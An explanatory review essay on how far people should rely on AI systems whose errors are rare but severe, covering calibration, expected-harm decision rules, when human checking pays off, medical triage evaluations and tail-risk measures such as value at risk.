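# Appropriate reliance on AI when failures are rare but severe

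## What does it mean to rely on an AI appropriately?

People rely on an AI system when they act on its output. A radiologist relies on software when she clears a scan because it flagged nothing, and a lawyer relies on a chatbot when he files a brief with citations it supplied. Their reliance is appropriate if the way they follow, check and override the system gives the best expected result, given what they know at the time. A radiologist who follows the software more often than that over-relies on it and may miss tumours, while one who follows it less often under-relies on it and may reject good advice.

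Long before modern AI, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied appropriate reliance in cockpits, control rooms and factories. Computer scientists later adopted much of their vocabulary. It works fairly well for a system that errs often and whose errors are all about equally serious, but less well when the system is almost always right and a single error can be disastrous.

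### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Whether the person then relies on the agent also depends on other things. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes.

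*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' self-reported reliance on an AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425). A staff survey about trust in a tool is therefore weak evidence of how often the staff follow its advice.

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of automation research. They called over-reliance "misuse" and attributed both biased decisions and monitoring failures to it (later sections discuss these monitoring failures as automation complacency). They called neglect of a useful system "disuse". False alarms commonly caused disuse, and they often occurred because designers had ignored how rare the dangerous condition was when they set the alarm. Lee and See give an example of each failure. The crew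 of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

### Two meanings of calibration

Lee and See's remedy was calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Trusting a system beyond its capability (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and trusting it too little (distrust) can lead to disuse. They added that trust should also be specific, reflecting what a particular function can do at a particular moment. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies this idea to legal AI, arguing that lawyers can check a tool's work in proportion to the risk only if they know the tool's strengths and weaknesses on each task.

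In statistics and machine learning, calibration is a property of stated probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes what this guarantees to people who use forecasts to make decisions. If the probabilities are calibrated, a person who takes them at face value and picks the action with the highest expected payoff loses nothing by doing so. If they are not, the payoff lost is a natural measure of the miscalibration. The paper takes the worst such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Real payoffs are not limited to that range, and the loss grows in proportion to the stakes. A loss of 0.001 on the paper's scale becomes 1,000 when the worst outcome is a million units below the best.

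An AI's confidence can be statistically calibrated without helping users find its errors. For example, an AI that is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 and reports 99.9% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the wrong answer from the right ones. A user whose trust matches the AI's overall accuracy has the same problem.

### Judging reliance by hindsight

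AI research commonly uses a simpler definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An early version appears in a US Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), *A Framework of Automation Use*. In principle, they defined misuse and disuse by consequences, so that a rational person relies on an aid whenever doing so increases gains or reduces losses. In their experiment, however, they measured misuse as participants' error rate when the aid was wrong (27%) and disuse as their error rate when it was right (13%). Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an aid that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers told them that missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious.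 This made the experiment tractable, but it meant that the measurements did not account for the severity of errors.

Later work often keeps the error rates but leaves out gains and losses. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The paper gives 0% as the optimum for both rates. Reaching it would require some way to tell, in each case, whether the AI is wrong.

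Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the common definition of appropriate reliance "outcome-graded" and argue that it is the wrong standard. In one of their examples, a patient who consults the best doctor in the world and has bad luck did not choose badly. In another, an AI makes the same recommendation on two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the common definition, following the AI was appropriate on one application and inappropriate on the other, although no one could have told them apart. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues more generally that a definition has to allow for how little the decision-maker knows at the time.

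Fok and Weld instead propose "strategy-graded" reliance, in which a person accepts the AI's recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They think relying on the AI is clearly appropriate if the person is unsure, even if the AI later turns out to have been wrong. This is hard to dispute on accuracy alone, but the example leaves out how much harm each error does. In 100,000 cases, the person makes 40,000 errors and the AI makes one. Relying on the AI is clearly better only if its one error does no more harm than the person's 40,000 combined. That will usually be true, but accuracy rates cannot establish it.

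### Reliance as a decision problem

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate appropriate reliance when it is graded by strategy. It starts from a contradiction in the common definition. When a human-AI team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, the human seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet in several experiments, most of the loss came from accepting wrong AI advice, which the common definition counts as over-reliance.

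Their own definition treats reliance as a frequency:

γ = Pr(the person chooses the AI's answer | the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

The condition matters because when a person already agrees with the AI, following it doesn't show whether they rely on it. The appropriate level of γ is that of a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right on cases of that sort, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The payoff this decision-maker earns is the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better on average. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that case-by-case judgement could add.

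In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 90% of the 80 ordinary cases but only 30% of the 20 odd-looking ones. Each correct answer earns one point.

| Policy | Share of disagreements in which the AI prevails | Expected correct answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI on ordinary cases only (benchmark) | 80% | 86 | 0 | 0 |
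| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 100% | 78 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Override the AI on 10 ordinary and 10 odd cases | 80% | 74 | 0 | 1.5 |

The last two columns split the lost payoff by cause, in units of the eight-point gap between the benchmark and the baseline. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Guo and colleagues measure it by calculating how well a rational decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. The person in the bottom row follows the AI at exactly the appropriate rate and still does worse than someone who never overrides it.

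Guo and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The participants over-relied on the AI, but correcting their overall rate of reliance would have gained very little, because most of the lost payoff was discrimination loss. In a second experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Telling users to be more sceptical may therefore achieve little if they are sceptical in the wrong cases.

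The calculation still includes some hindsight. Nearly every case in these experiments is unique, so a rational decision-maker fitted to the data in effect knows each outcome in advance. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. Their method also requires the person's own answer from before they saw the AI's, which many workplaces never record.

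For rare and severe failures, the framework's important feature is that whoever applies it must supply a payoff function. The table gives every correct answer one point, so payoff and accuracy coincide. Suppose instead that in all 100 disagreements the AI answers "benign" and the person answers "malignant", and that a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy. On an ordinary case, following the AI has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for following the person. The rational decision-maker therefore sides with the person every time, and appropriate reliance drops from 80% to zero even though the AI's accuracy hasn't changed.

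Putting payoffs into a model does not guarantee this result. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a rule for accepting advice that includes a reward r for a correct decision, a penalty b for a wrong one and an effort cost c for working the case out alone. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if

P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − c / (r + b)

With r = b = 1 and c = 0.2, accepting advice is worthwhile even if the AI is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the person. Raising the penalty to 99 shrinks this margin to 0.2 points, since higher stakes justify more effort. But the rule applies the same penalty to every error, whoever makes it, so it can't account for an AI that makes fewer but worse errors than a person.

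### What studies count as appropriate reliance

Most experiments still judge reliance in hindsight. Raees and Papangelis searched the literature up to December 2025 and found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten took the traditional approach of checking whether the final decision was correct. Another ten used a pair of ratios that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023; *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. The remaining two studies examined how much AI sways decisions, for better or worse.

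These approaches can classify the same event differently. If the person and the AI are both wrong and the person stays wrong, the traditional view counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer's ratios exclude it. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not settled on a measure. They list ten formulas, none of which weights errors by the harm they cause. The studies also differ from high-stakes work, since 20 of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

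Rare failures cause further problems for such measures. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, an experiment with 1,000 trials will contain about one case that could count towards relative self-reliance, and none if the person was also wrong in that case. Scores can also rise when people have not become better at judging the AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the separate assessments that the AI had made from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the AI more, although agreement was no sign of accuracy. Their appropriate-reliance score rose, just short of statistical significance, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was usually right, following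 it more was enough to improve the score.

If an AI is right 999 times in 1,000, a person who always follows it behaves "appropriately" in 99.9% of cases by the hindsight standard, but catches none of its failures. A hospital that uses this AI for 100,000 cases a year can expect about 100 errors, any of which could kill a patient. The staff don't know in advance which cases these are, but they still have to decide whether to accept the output, check it or stop using the system. They can estimate the number of errors from the system's accuracy, but not how much harm those errors will do or whether anyone would catch them.

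## Should reliance follow how often the AI is right or how much harm its errors do?

An AI that makes fewer errors than another can still do more harm if its errors are worse. Anyone deciding how far to rely on an AI therefore has to choose between two views. On the accuracy view, people should rely on an AI to the extent that it is usually right, while on the expected-harm view, they should rely on it to the extent that doing so lowers the total loss they can expect. Both lead to the same decision about many everyday tools, but they can lead to opposite decisions when some errors do far more harm than others.

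### The case for average accuracy

*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues) describes the accuracy view as widely accepted in research on AI-assisted decisions. On this view, if a system is right 80% of the time, an expert should follow it in about 80% of cases. Taken literally, this is poor advice. A person who is right 60% of the time and follows the system in a random 80% of cases will be right 76% of the time, but would be right 80% of the time by always following it. The more defensible version of the view is that, for each kind of case, people should rely on whichever is more accurate, the AI or the person.

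Basing reliance on how often the AI is right has advantages. Anyone with a set of cases and their correct answers can measure accuracy by counting, and almost anyone can understand the result. This approach also doesn't require deciding how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer, so nobody can skew the result by choosing a convenient figure.

Loss figures are sometimes wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) examined the loss table supplied with a public dataset of German loan applications. The table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But the bank gets no cash flow from a refused applicant, whether or not he would have repaid, so the two figures for refusal should have been equal. Whoever drew up the table had counted a missed profit as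 a cost without counting the profit on a good loan as a gain.

Accuracy also gives the right ranking when all errors cost the same. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state the exact relation for yes-or-no decisions. Let a false alarm cost k and a miss cost 1 − k, and let R be the average loss per case. When k = ½,

accuracy = 1 − 2R

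so the most accurate system is also the one that does the least harm. For other values of k the two rankings can differ. Flores and colleagues think that equal costs are rare in practice. In criminal sentencing, for example, they would make a wrongful imprisonment exactly as bad as a wrongful release. Yet when they used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for such systems at two of them, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers.

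Accuracy can also be hard to measure. Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that some judgements, such as which student to admit, can't be verified when they are made, and perhaps can never be verified for a single case. Expected harm has the same problem, because estimating it also requires knowing which outputs were errors.

### The case for expected harm

Elkan's rule for unequal losses is to work out the expected cost of each available action and take the lowest. If C(i, j) is the cost of acting as if i were true when j is true, and P(j) is the probability of j in the case at hand, the best action is the i that minimises

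Σⱼ P(j) · C(i, j)

The harm from an error can be lost money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. Because some errors do more harm than others, it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Elkan supplies figures for this example, and they show how much the stakes matter. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Putting these into the rule, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

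(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

When a fraud detector labels a payment legitimate, the bank should override it if the chance that the label is wrong exceeds 15.5% for a $100 payment or 2.3% for a $5,000 payment. Suppose the detector labels one payment of each size legitimate and has a 5% chance of being wrong about each. The bank should follow the detector on the $100 payment and override it on the $5,000 payment, although the detector is equally likely to be right about both.

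When correct decisions do no harm, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. In the earlier example, where a missed tumour was ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Standard learning methods in effect use a threshold of 50%. Elkan recommended training the system in the usual way, then weighing the harms using the probabilities it produces. The documentation of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, now includes a worked example of this kind that cites his paper.

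The same reasoning applies to choosing between systems. Imagine two triage tools, each tested on the same 10,000 patients.

| | Errors costing 1 unit | Errors costing 500 units | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 200 | 0 | 98% | 200 |
| Tool B | 48 | 2 | 99.5% | 1,048 |

Tool B makes a quarter as many errors as Tool A but does five times as much harm, almost all of it to two patients.

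Choosing between the tools does not require a figure as precise as 500, which looks like the kind of invented number that defenders of accuracy object to. If a severe error does S units of harm, Tool B does less harm than Tool A only when 48 + 2S is below 200, so S must be below 76. A hospital that is confident a severe error is at least 100 times as bad as a mild one can choose Tool A without settling on an exact number. The defenders of accuracy are still right that the figure can decide the result. The maker of Tool B could set S at 50, report a total harm of 148, and advertise its product as the safer one. Ranking the tools by accuracy doesn't remove this problem, because it amounts to setting S at 1.

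### Errors that cluster in severe cases

Every case has a severity, the loss that would follow if the AI got that case wrong and nobody corrected it. Every case also has a failure rate, the probability that the AI gets it wrong. Expected harm per case is the average of the product of the two, and by a standard identity

mean harm = mean failure rate × mean severity + covariance of failure rate and severity

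The covariance is positive if the AI fails more often when failure would be worse, and negative if it fails more often in milder cases. Accuracy determines the mean failure rate but not the covariance. In another invented example, 90% of cases are routine, with a severity of 1, and 10% are serious, with a severity of 100. Three AIs are each right 99% of the time.

| Failure rate, routine cases | Failure rate, serious cases | Mean rate × mean severity, per 10,000 cases | Covariance, per 10,000 cases | Total harm |
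|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 1,090 | 0 | 1,090 |
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 1,090 | +4,455 | 5,545 |
| 1.1% | 0.1% | 1,090 | −891 | 199 |

The worst of these systems does 28 times as much harm as the best, but a buyer who knew only their exact accuracy and the exact average severity of the cases could not tell them apart.

Evidence from medical triage suggests that errors can be either more or less common in the cases where they would do the most harm. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions from respiratory patients, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 failed to recommend an acceptable level of care in 11% of all its responses and 16% of its 50 responses to high-risk cases. The corresponding figures were 18% and 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 25% and 38% for Grok 4.1. In *Evaluation of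 Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy and generally recognised the cases that needed immediate emergency care. When they erred, they mostly confused routine appointments with staying at home. However, half of the urology cases were emergencies, a much higher share than a public chatbot would receive.

The most widely discussed result of this kind concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. Where there was a single correct answer, it was right 93% of the time about patients who should see a doctor within weeks, but only 48% of the time about emergencies. In the other 33 of 64 emergency responses, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to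 48 hours when the patient should have gone straight to hospital. It was also wrong in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home, mostly because it suggested an unnecessary appointment. Accuracy gives every error equal weight, so these 83 errors lower the overall score more than twice as much as the 33 emergency errors.

The emergency figure is fragile because it rests on four vignettes covering two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, the tool never recommended too little care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how six other models handled the original cases. On the four emergency vignettes, these models recommended too little care in 17% of responses in the original answer format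 and in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text. All of the apparent failures in free text were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the graders had to fit into a four-level scale. Overall accuracy on all 60 cases was similar in the two formats (82% and 79%). An estimate of accuracy can therefore be fairly stable while the estimate of the worst errors is not. This is a practical but weak argument for basing reliance on accuracy, since overall accuracy doesn't measure the risk of a severe error, which a patient would care about.

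### When a check does more good than harm

Expected harm also determines whether a person should check an AI's output before acting on it. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and an uncorrected error costs L. A check costs c in time and effort and catches a share d of the AI's errors. The reviewer also rejects correct outputs at a rate f, and each of these false overrides costs M. Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. With a check, it is

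c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·M

The terms are the cost of the check, the harm from errors that the reviewer misses, and the harm from false overrides. Comparing the two totals gives the rule. Check only if

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

Suppose an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, and each error costs 10,000. A reviewer who checks every output catches half of the errors but wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. Each check costs 2, and each wrong rejection costs 500. On average, checking saves 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5 per case and costs 2 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 500, or about 7, so it does more harm than good even though the errors are severe.

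This happens because correct outputs are far more common than errors. In 1,000 cases the reviewer will have an even chance of catching the one error and will make about ten false overrides, or 20 for each error caught. Those 20 cost about 10,000 in total, which is what catching the error saves, so even if the checks took no time, they would barely break even.

With the other figures unchanged, checking becomes worthwhile if the rate of false overrides falls below about 0.6%, the reviewer catches more than about 70% of errors, or L exceeds about 14,000. Severity therefore matters, but only in combination with how many errors the reviewer catches and how often they override the AI when it is right.

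Leaving out the losses from false overrides is an easy mistake that makes checking look better than it is. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that if false alarms are unlimited and carry no penalty, "rejecting everything would detect every error." In the example, a reviewer who rejected everything would prevent all of the AI's expected harm, which is 10 per case, but the false overrides would cause a loss of about 500 per case.

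*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a similar decision. Its basic model has no false overrides, but it includes two complications that the rule above omits. First, catching an error doesn't guarantee a correct result, because the worker then has to redo the task and may also fail. If the reviewer in the example got the redone case right 90% of the time, the saving would fall from 5 to 4.5. Second, the worker who decides whether to check may not bear the full loss from an error. If false overrides are ignored, each check in the example takes effort worth 2 and saves the hospital 5. A reviewer who bears all of the effort but only a tenth of the loss gains just 0.5 from each check, so skipping it is rational for the reviewer but bad for the hospital. Training the reviewer to judge the AI better would not help, because the choice doesn't come from bias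 or misunderstanding.

Checks can also be partial. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than a person, checked briefs that another AI had drafted. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Covering every line took nine lookups, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. A single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, so one lookup was worthwhile above an error rate of 3/(0.32 × 600), or about 1.6%. A quick check can therefore make sense for failures that are too rare to justify a thorough one, provided that it causes few false overrides.

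The share of errors caught can depend on their severity. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of AI workers whose majority vote goes to a verifier. The verifier errs in 2% of ordinary cases but, in some scenarios, in half or all of the cases where the workers fail together. The benefit of a check is the workers' error rate minus the verifier's, so a verifier that usually does well can add nothing in the cases that matter most. For a human reviewer, d should be the share of severe errors caught, because a figure based on all errors may mostly reflect trivial ones such as typing mistakes.

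Finally, the work of checking, c, can be large enough to decide the matter by itself. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool is worth using even with full review when checking takes much less work than doing the task, as with copying fields out of a document, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding the case from scratch. On this account, a firm choosing a tool should ask whether it can signal when it is wrong and whether its citations are traceable, since both affect how long a review takes.

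### Comparing the AI's errors with a person's

If an AI errs less often than a person and their errors are equally harmful, raising the stakes strengthens the case for using the AI. Suppose an error does 10,000 units of harm whoever makes it, and the AI errs in 0.1% of cases and a person in 0.3%. The expected harm per case is 10 units with the AI and 30 with the person. If an error did 100,000 units of harm, the figures would be 100 and 300, so the AI's advantage would grow from 20 units to 200. Severity alone therefore doesn't support the common claim that a decision is too important to leave to an AI.

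Weighing errors by severity favours relying on the person only if the person's errors are milder or fall in less serious cases. If Tool A in the triage example were a nurse, the hospital should prefer the nurse to Tool B, even though the nurse makes four times as many errors. The comparison is always between the total expected harm from each, and in the framework of Guo and colleagues it corresponds to the baseline of following whichever does better on average.

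*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured the potential harm of AI medical advice in 100 cases based on real requests from physicians to specialists. Specialists and other physicians rated how much harm would follow from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. Following the AI's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. These rates are alarming for medicine, but doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the same cases.

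Comparing AI with physicians is more useful than comparing it with doing nothing, which is a low bar. Wu and colleagues randomly varied whether 101 US physicians could use AI when writing plans for these cases, then scored the plans, weighting severe errors most heavily. Physicians did better with access to AI than with conventional resources alone, but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had made. These results don't show that patients would have been better off without the physicians, because the study measured only the potential harm of written plans for outpatient consultations. Its automated grader also often counted an action as omitted when a plan merely implied it. The study does show that physicians' errors, like the AI's, could be severe.

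### Probabilities for unequal losses

The rules for acting and checking both work best with a failure rate for the specific case. The AI's own confidence is the obvious source for that rate, so it matters whether that confidence is good enough to use when some errors do more harm than others.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) show in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that the usual test, which checks only whether the AI's confidence in its top answer is calibrated, is not sufficient for every decision-maker. They prove that it is sufficient for one who loses nothing when right, the same amount for any wrong answer, and a fixed amount for answering "I don't know". But an AI may be 90% confident that a skin lesion is a harmless mole, and be right 90% of the time when it is that confident, and a doctor still needs to know whether the other 10% are mostly melanomas or mostly other harmless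 conditions.

They propose a stronger property called decision calibration. Let ℓ be the decision-maker's loss, δ the rule that turns a prediction into an action, Y the true outcome, and Ŷ an imaginary outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities p̂. The predictions are decision-calibrated for a set of losses and decision rules if, for all of them,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))]

The left side is the average loss the decision-maker would expect from the predictions, and the right side is the average loss that actually occurs. If the two match, the decision-maker knows in advance how much harm to expect, and no other rule in the set would do better than taking the predictions at face value.

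Zhao and colleagues tested whether a classifier's probabilities could predict the losses from decisions based on them. The classifier sorted images of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. A hypothetical hospital used its output to decide whether to treat each patient, and failing to treat a malignant lesion was far worse than treating a benign one. The true loss was generally much greater than the probabilities implied until the researchers adjusted them, after which the two almost matched. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, so a hospital tracking accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

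The guarantee concerns averages over many patients, and Zhao and colleagues warn against applying it to any individual patient. It is also approximate, and the error it allows grows with the stakes, as does the payoff lost to miscalibration. If the largest loss is 10,000, a tolerance of 0.001 allows an error of 10 per case, which equals the AI's entire expected harm in the checking example.

*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is also computationally inefficient, even for decisions between two actions. Other researchers have turned to the measure described in the previous section, the worst loss that miscalibration could cause any decision-maker. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can estimate this loss reliably from a finite sample only if they limit the ways of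 correcting the predictions, for example to those that keep the predictions in the same order.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that if every prediction in a sample is slightly different, even a perfect forecaster looks bad compared with someone who can use hindsight to choose the best action for each one separately. They propose that decision-makers round the predictions before acting on them, so that there are many cases at each value. This restores the guarantee, but rounding can hide rare failures. In an older version of the method that they describe, a million test cases would support roughly 100 values, one percentage point apart, and the method rounds predictions down. A predicted failure rate of 0.1% would become zero, and nobody following the rounded figure would ever check the AI's output. The new measure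 needs fewer cases for the same precision, though it also relies on a form of rounding.

### Can all losses go on one scale?

The most basic objection to the expected-harm view is that it adds up harms that have no common unit. A death, an unnecessary operation and a wrongly refused loan differ in kind, and they happen to different people. Flores and colleagues discuss prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer may be fatal and needless treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. Patients who agree about the value of survival can reasonably disagree about how bad the side effects are.

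Weighing errors by their harm requires less information than it seems to. Elkan shows that multiplying all the losses by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best decision unchanged. For a choice between two actions with two possible outcomes, the losses matter only through a single probability threshold. People can set that threshold without assigning a monetary value to a life, but they do have to judge how many needless treatments they would accept to avoid one missed cancer.

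They can also give that judgement as a range. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with tamoxifen, a drug that doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. Guidelines variously recommend it when the risk is above 1.66%, 2% or 3%. These thresholds imply that leaving a future cancer untreated is between about 32 and 59 times as bad as treating a woman unnecessarily. The researchers compared four prediction models, one of them tuned to a threshold of 2%. The tuned model was clearly the worst when results were averaged over every possible threshold, but the best when they were averaged over the range that the guidelines cover. Moderate changes to that range made no difference, so people who disagreed about the right threshold could still have agreed on the model.

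A second reply is that anyone who chooses a tool implicitly compares losses, even if they refuse to do so explicitly. A hospital that buys Tool B has accepted two severe errors in exchange for 152 fewer mild ones, whether or not anyone calculated this. The reply is right that the hospital made a trade, but it doesn't show that the trade was good or that the hospital has a stable rate of exchange it could apply to other choices.

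There is some evidence that experts can agree on severity within one field. In the study by Wu and colleagues, three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale, and their ratings of clearly appropriate and inappropriate actions fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three raters agreed. But they asked only about medical harm to the patient and excluded financial costs, so the result provides little evidence about whether experts can agree when comparing different kinds of harm.

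The objection is therefore strongest when the plausible range of losses includes the point at which the decision changes. If reasonable people judge a severe triage error to be anywhere from 20 to 500 times as harmful as a mild one, the break-even figure of 76 falls inside that range, and the hospital cannot choose between the tools by arithmetic alone. It can still report mild and severe errors separately, so that whoever is accountable for the choice can see the tradeoff that a single accuracy figure would hide.

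People who agree on how bad each loss would be may still reject expected harm as the way to compare them. In the checking example, the AI's expected harm of 10 per case comes from a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000. A certain loss of 10 in every case has the same expected harm, but a risk-averse person would consider the small chance of losing 10,000 worse.

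## Is expected harm enough when the worst outcome is catastrophic?

A hospital that prefers a certain loss of 10 to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 is not necessarily making a mistake, even though the expected loss is the same. Defenders of expected harm argue that a catastrophe is an outcome with a very large loss, so anyone who estimates that loss correctly has already allowed for it. Critics want a separate limit on the worst outcomes that applies no matter how much harm is reduced elsewhere.

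The defenders can appeal to expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Under this theory, a person gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if they were doing this. Utility need not be proportional to money or to the number of people harmed. If the hospital thinks losing 10,000 is more than 1,000 times as bad as losing 10, it can use a larger L and accept the certain loss.

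Critics object that L then has to express both how bad an outcome is and how much the hospital dislikes gambling. They also cite the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that utilities which account for ordinary caution about small stakes imply absurd caution about large ones. Suppose a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were. If their utilities alone explain the refusal, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all.

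### Small risks over many uses

If an AI fails catastrophically with probability p on each of n independent uses, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a one-in-a-million failure, this is 9.5% over 100,000 uses, 63% over a million and 99.995% over ten million.

Expected harm already accounts for repeated use. If each of n uses has probability p of a failure that causes harm L, the expected number of failures is n·p and the expected harm is n·p·L. With a one-in-a-million risk per use, a million uses give one expected failure and an expected harm of L. People make mistakes when they judge each use separately. If a million users each dismiss that risk as negligible, they will probably cause at least one failure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, guards against this mistake by requiring every rate to come with its unit of exposure and its denominator.

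### Rules that limit the worst outcomes

A chance constraint is a cap on the probability of a large loss. If C is the harm, ℓ the largest tolerable harm and ε the permitted probability of exceeding it, the constraint is

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this is the same as capping the "value at risk" at ℓ. The value at risk is the smallest loss that the outcome exceeds with probability at most ε.

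The result depends heavily on ℓ. In the previous section's triage example, Tool A made 200 mild errors in 10,000 patients, while Tool B made 48 mild errors and two severe ones. If a hospital allows at most 1% of patients to be harmed at all, it must reject Tool A and accept Tool B. If it instead allows at most one patient in 10,000 to suffer more than 100 units of harm, it must accept Tool A and reject Tool B. Neither constraint distinguishes a severe error that causes 500 units of harm from one that causes five million. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) makes the general point that value at risk limits how often failures happen but carries no information about how bad they are.

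Conditional value at risk addresses this by averaging the harm in the worst ε share of cases. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) credits Rockafellar and Uryasev with introducing it for general loss distributions in 2002. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the formula

CVaR_ε = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, for τ from 1 − ε to 1

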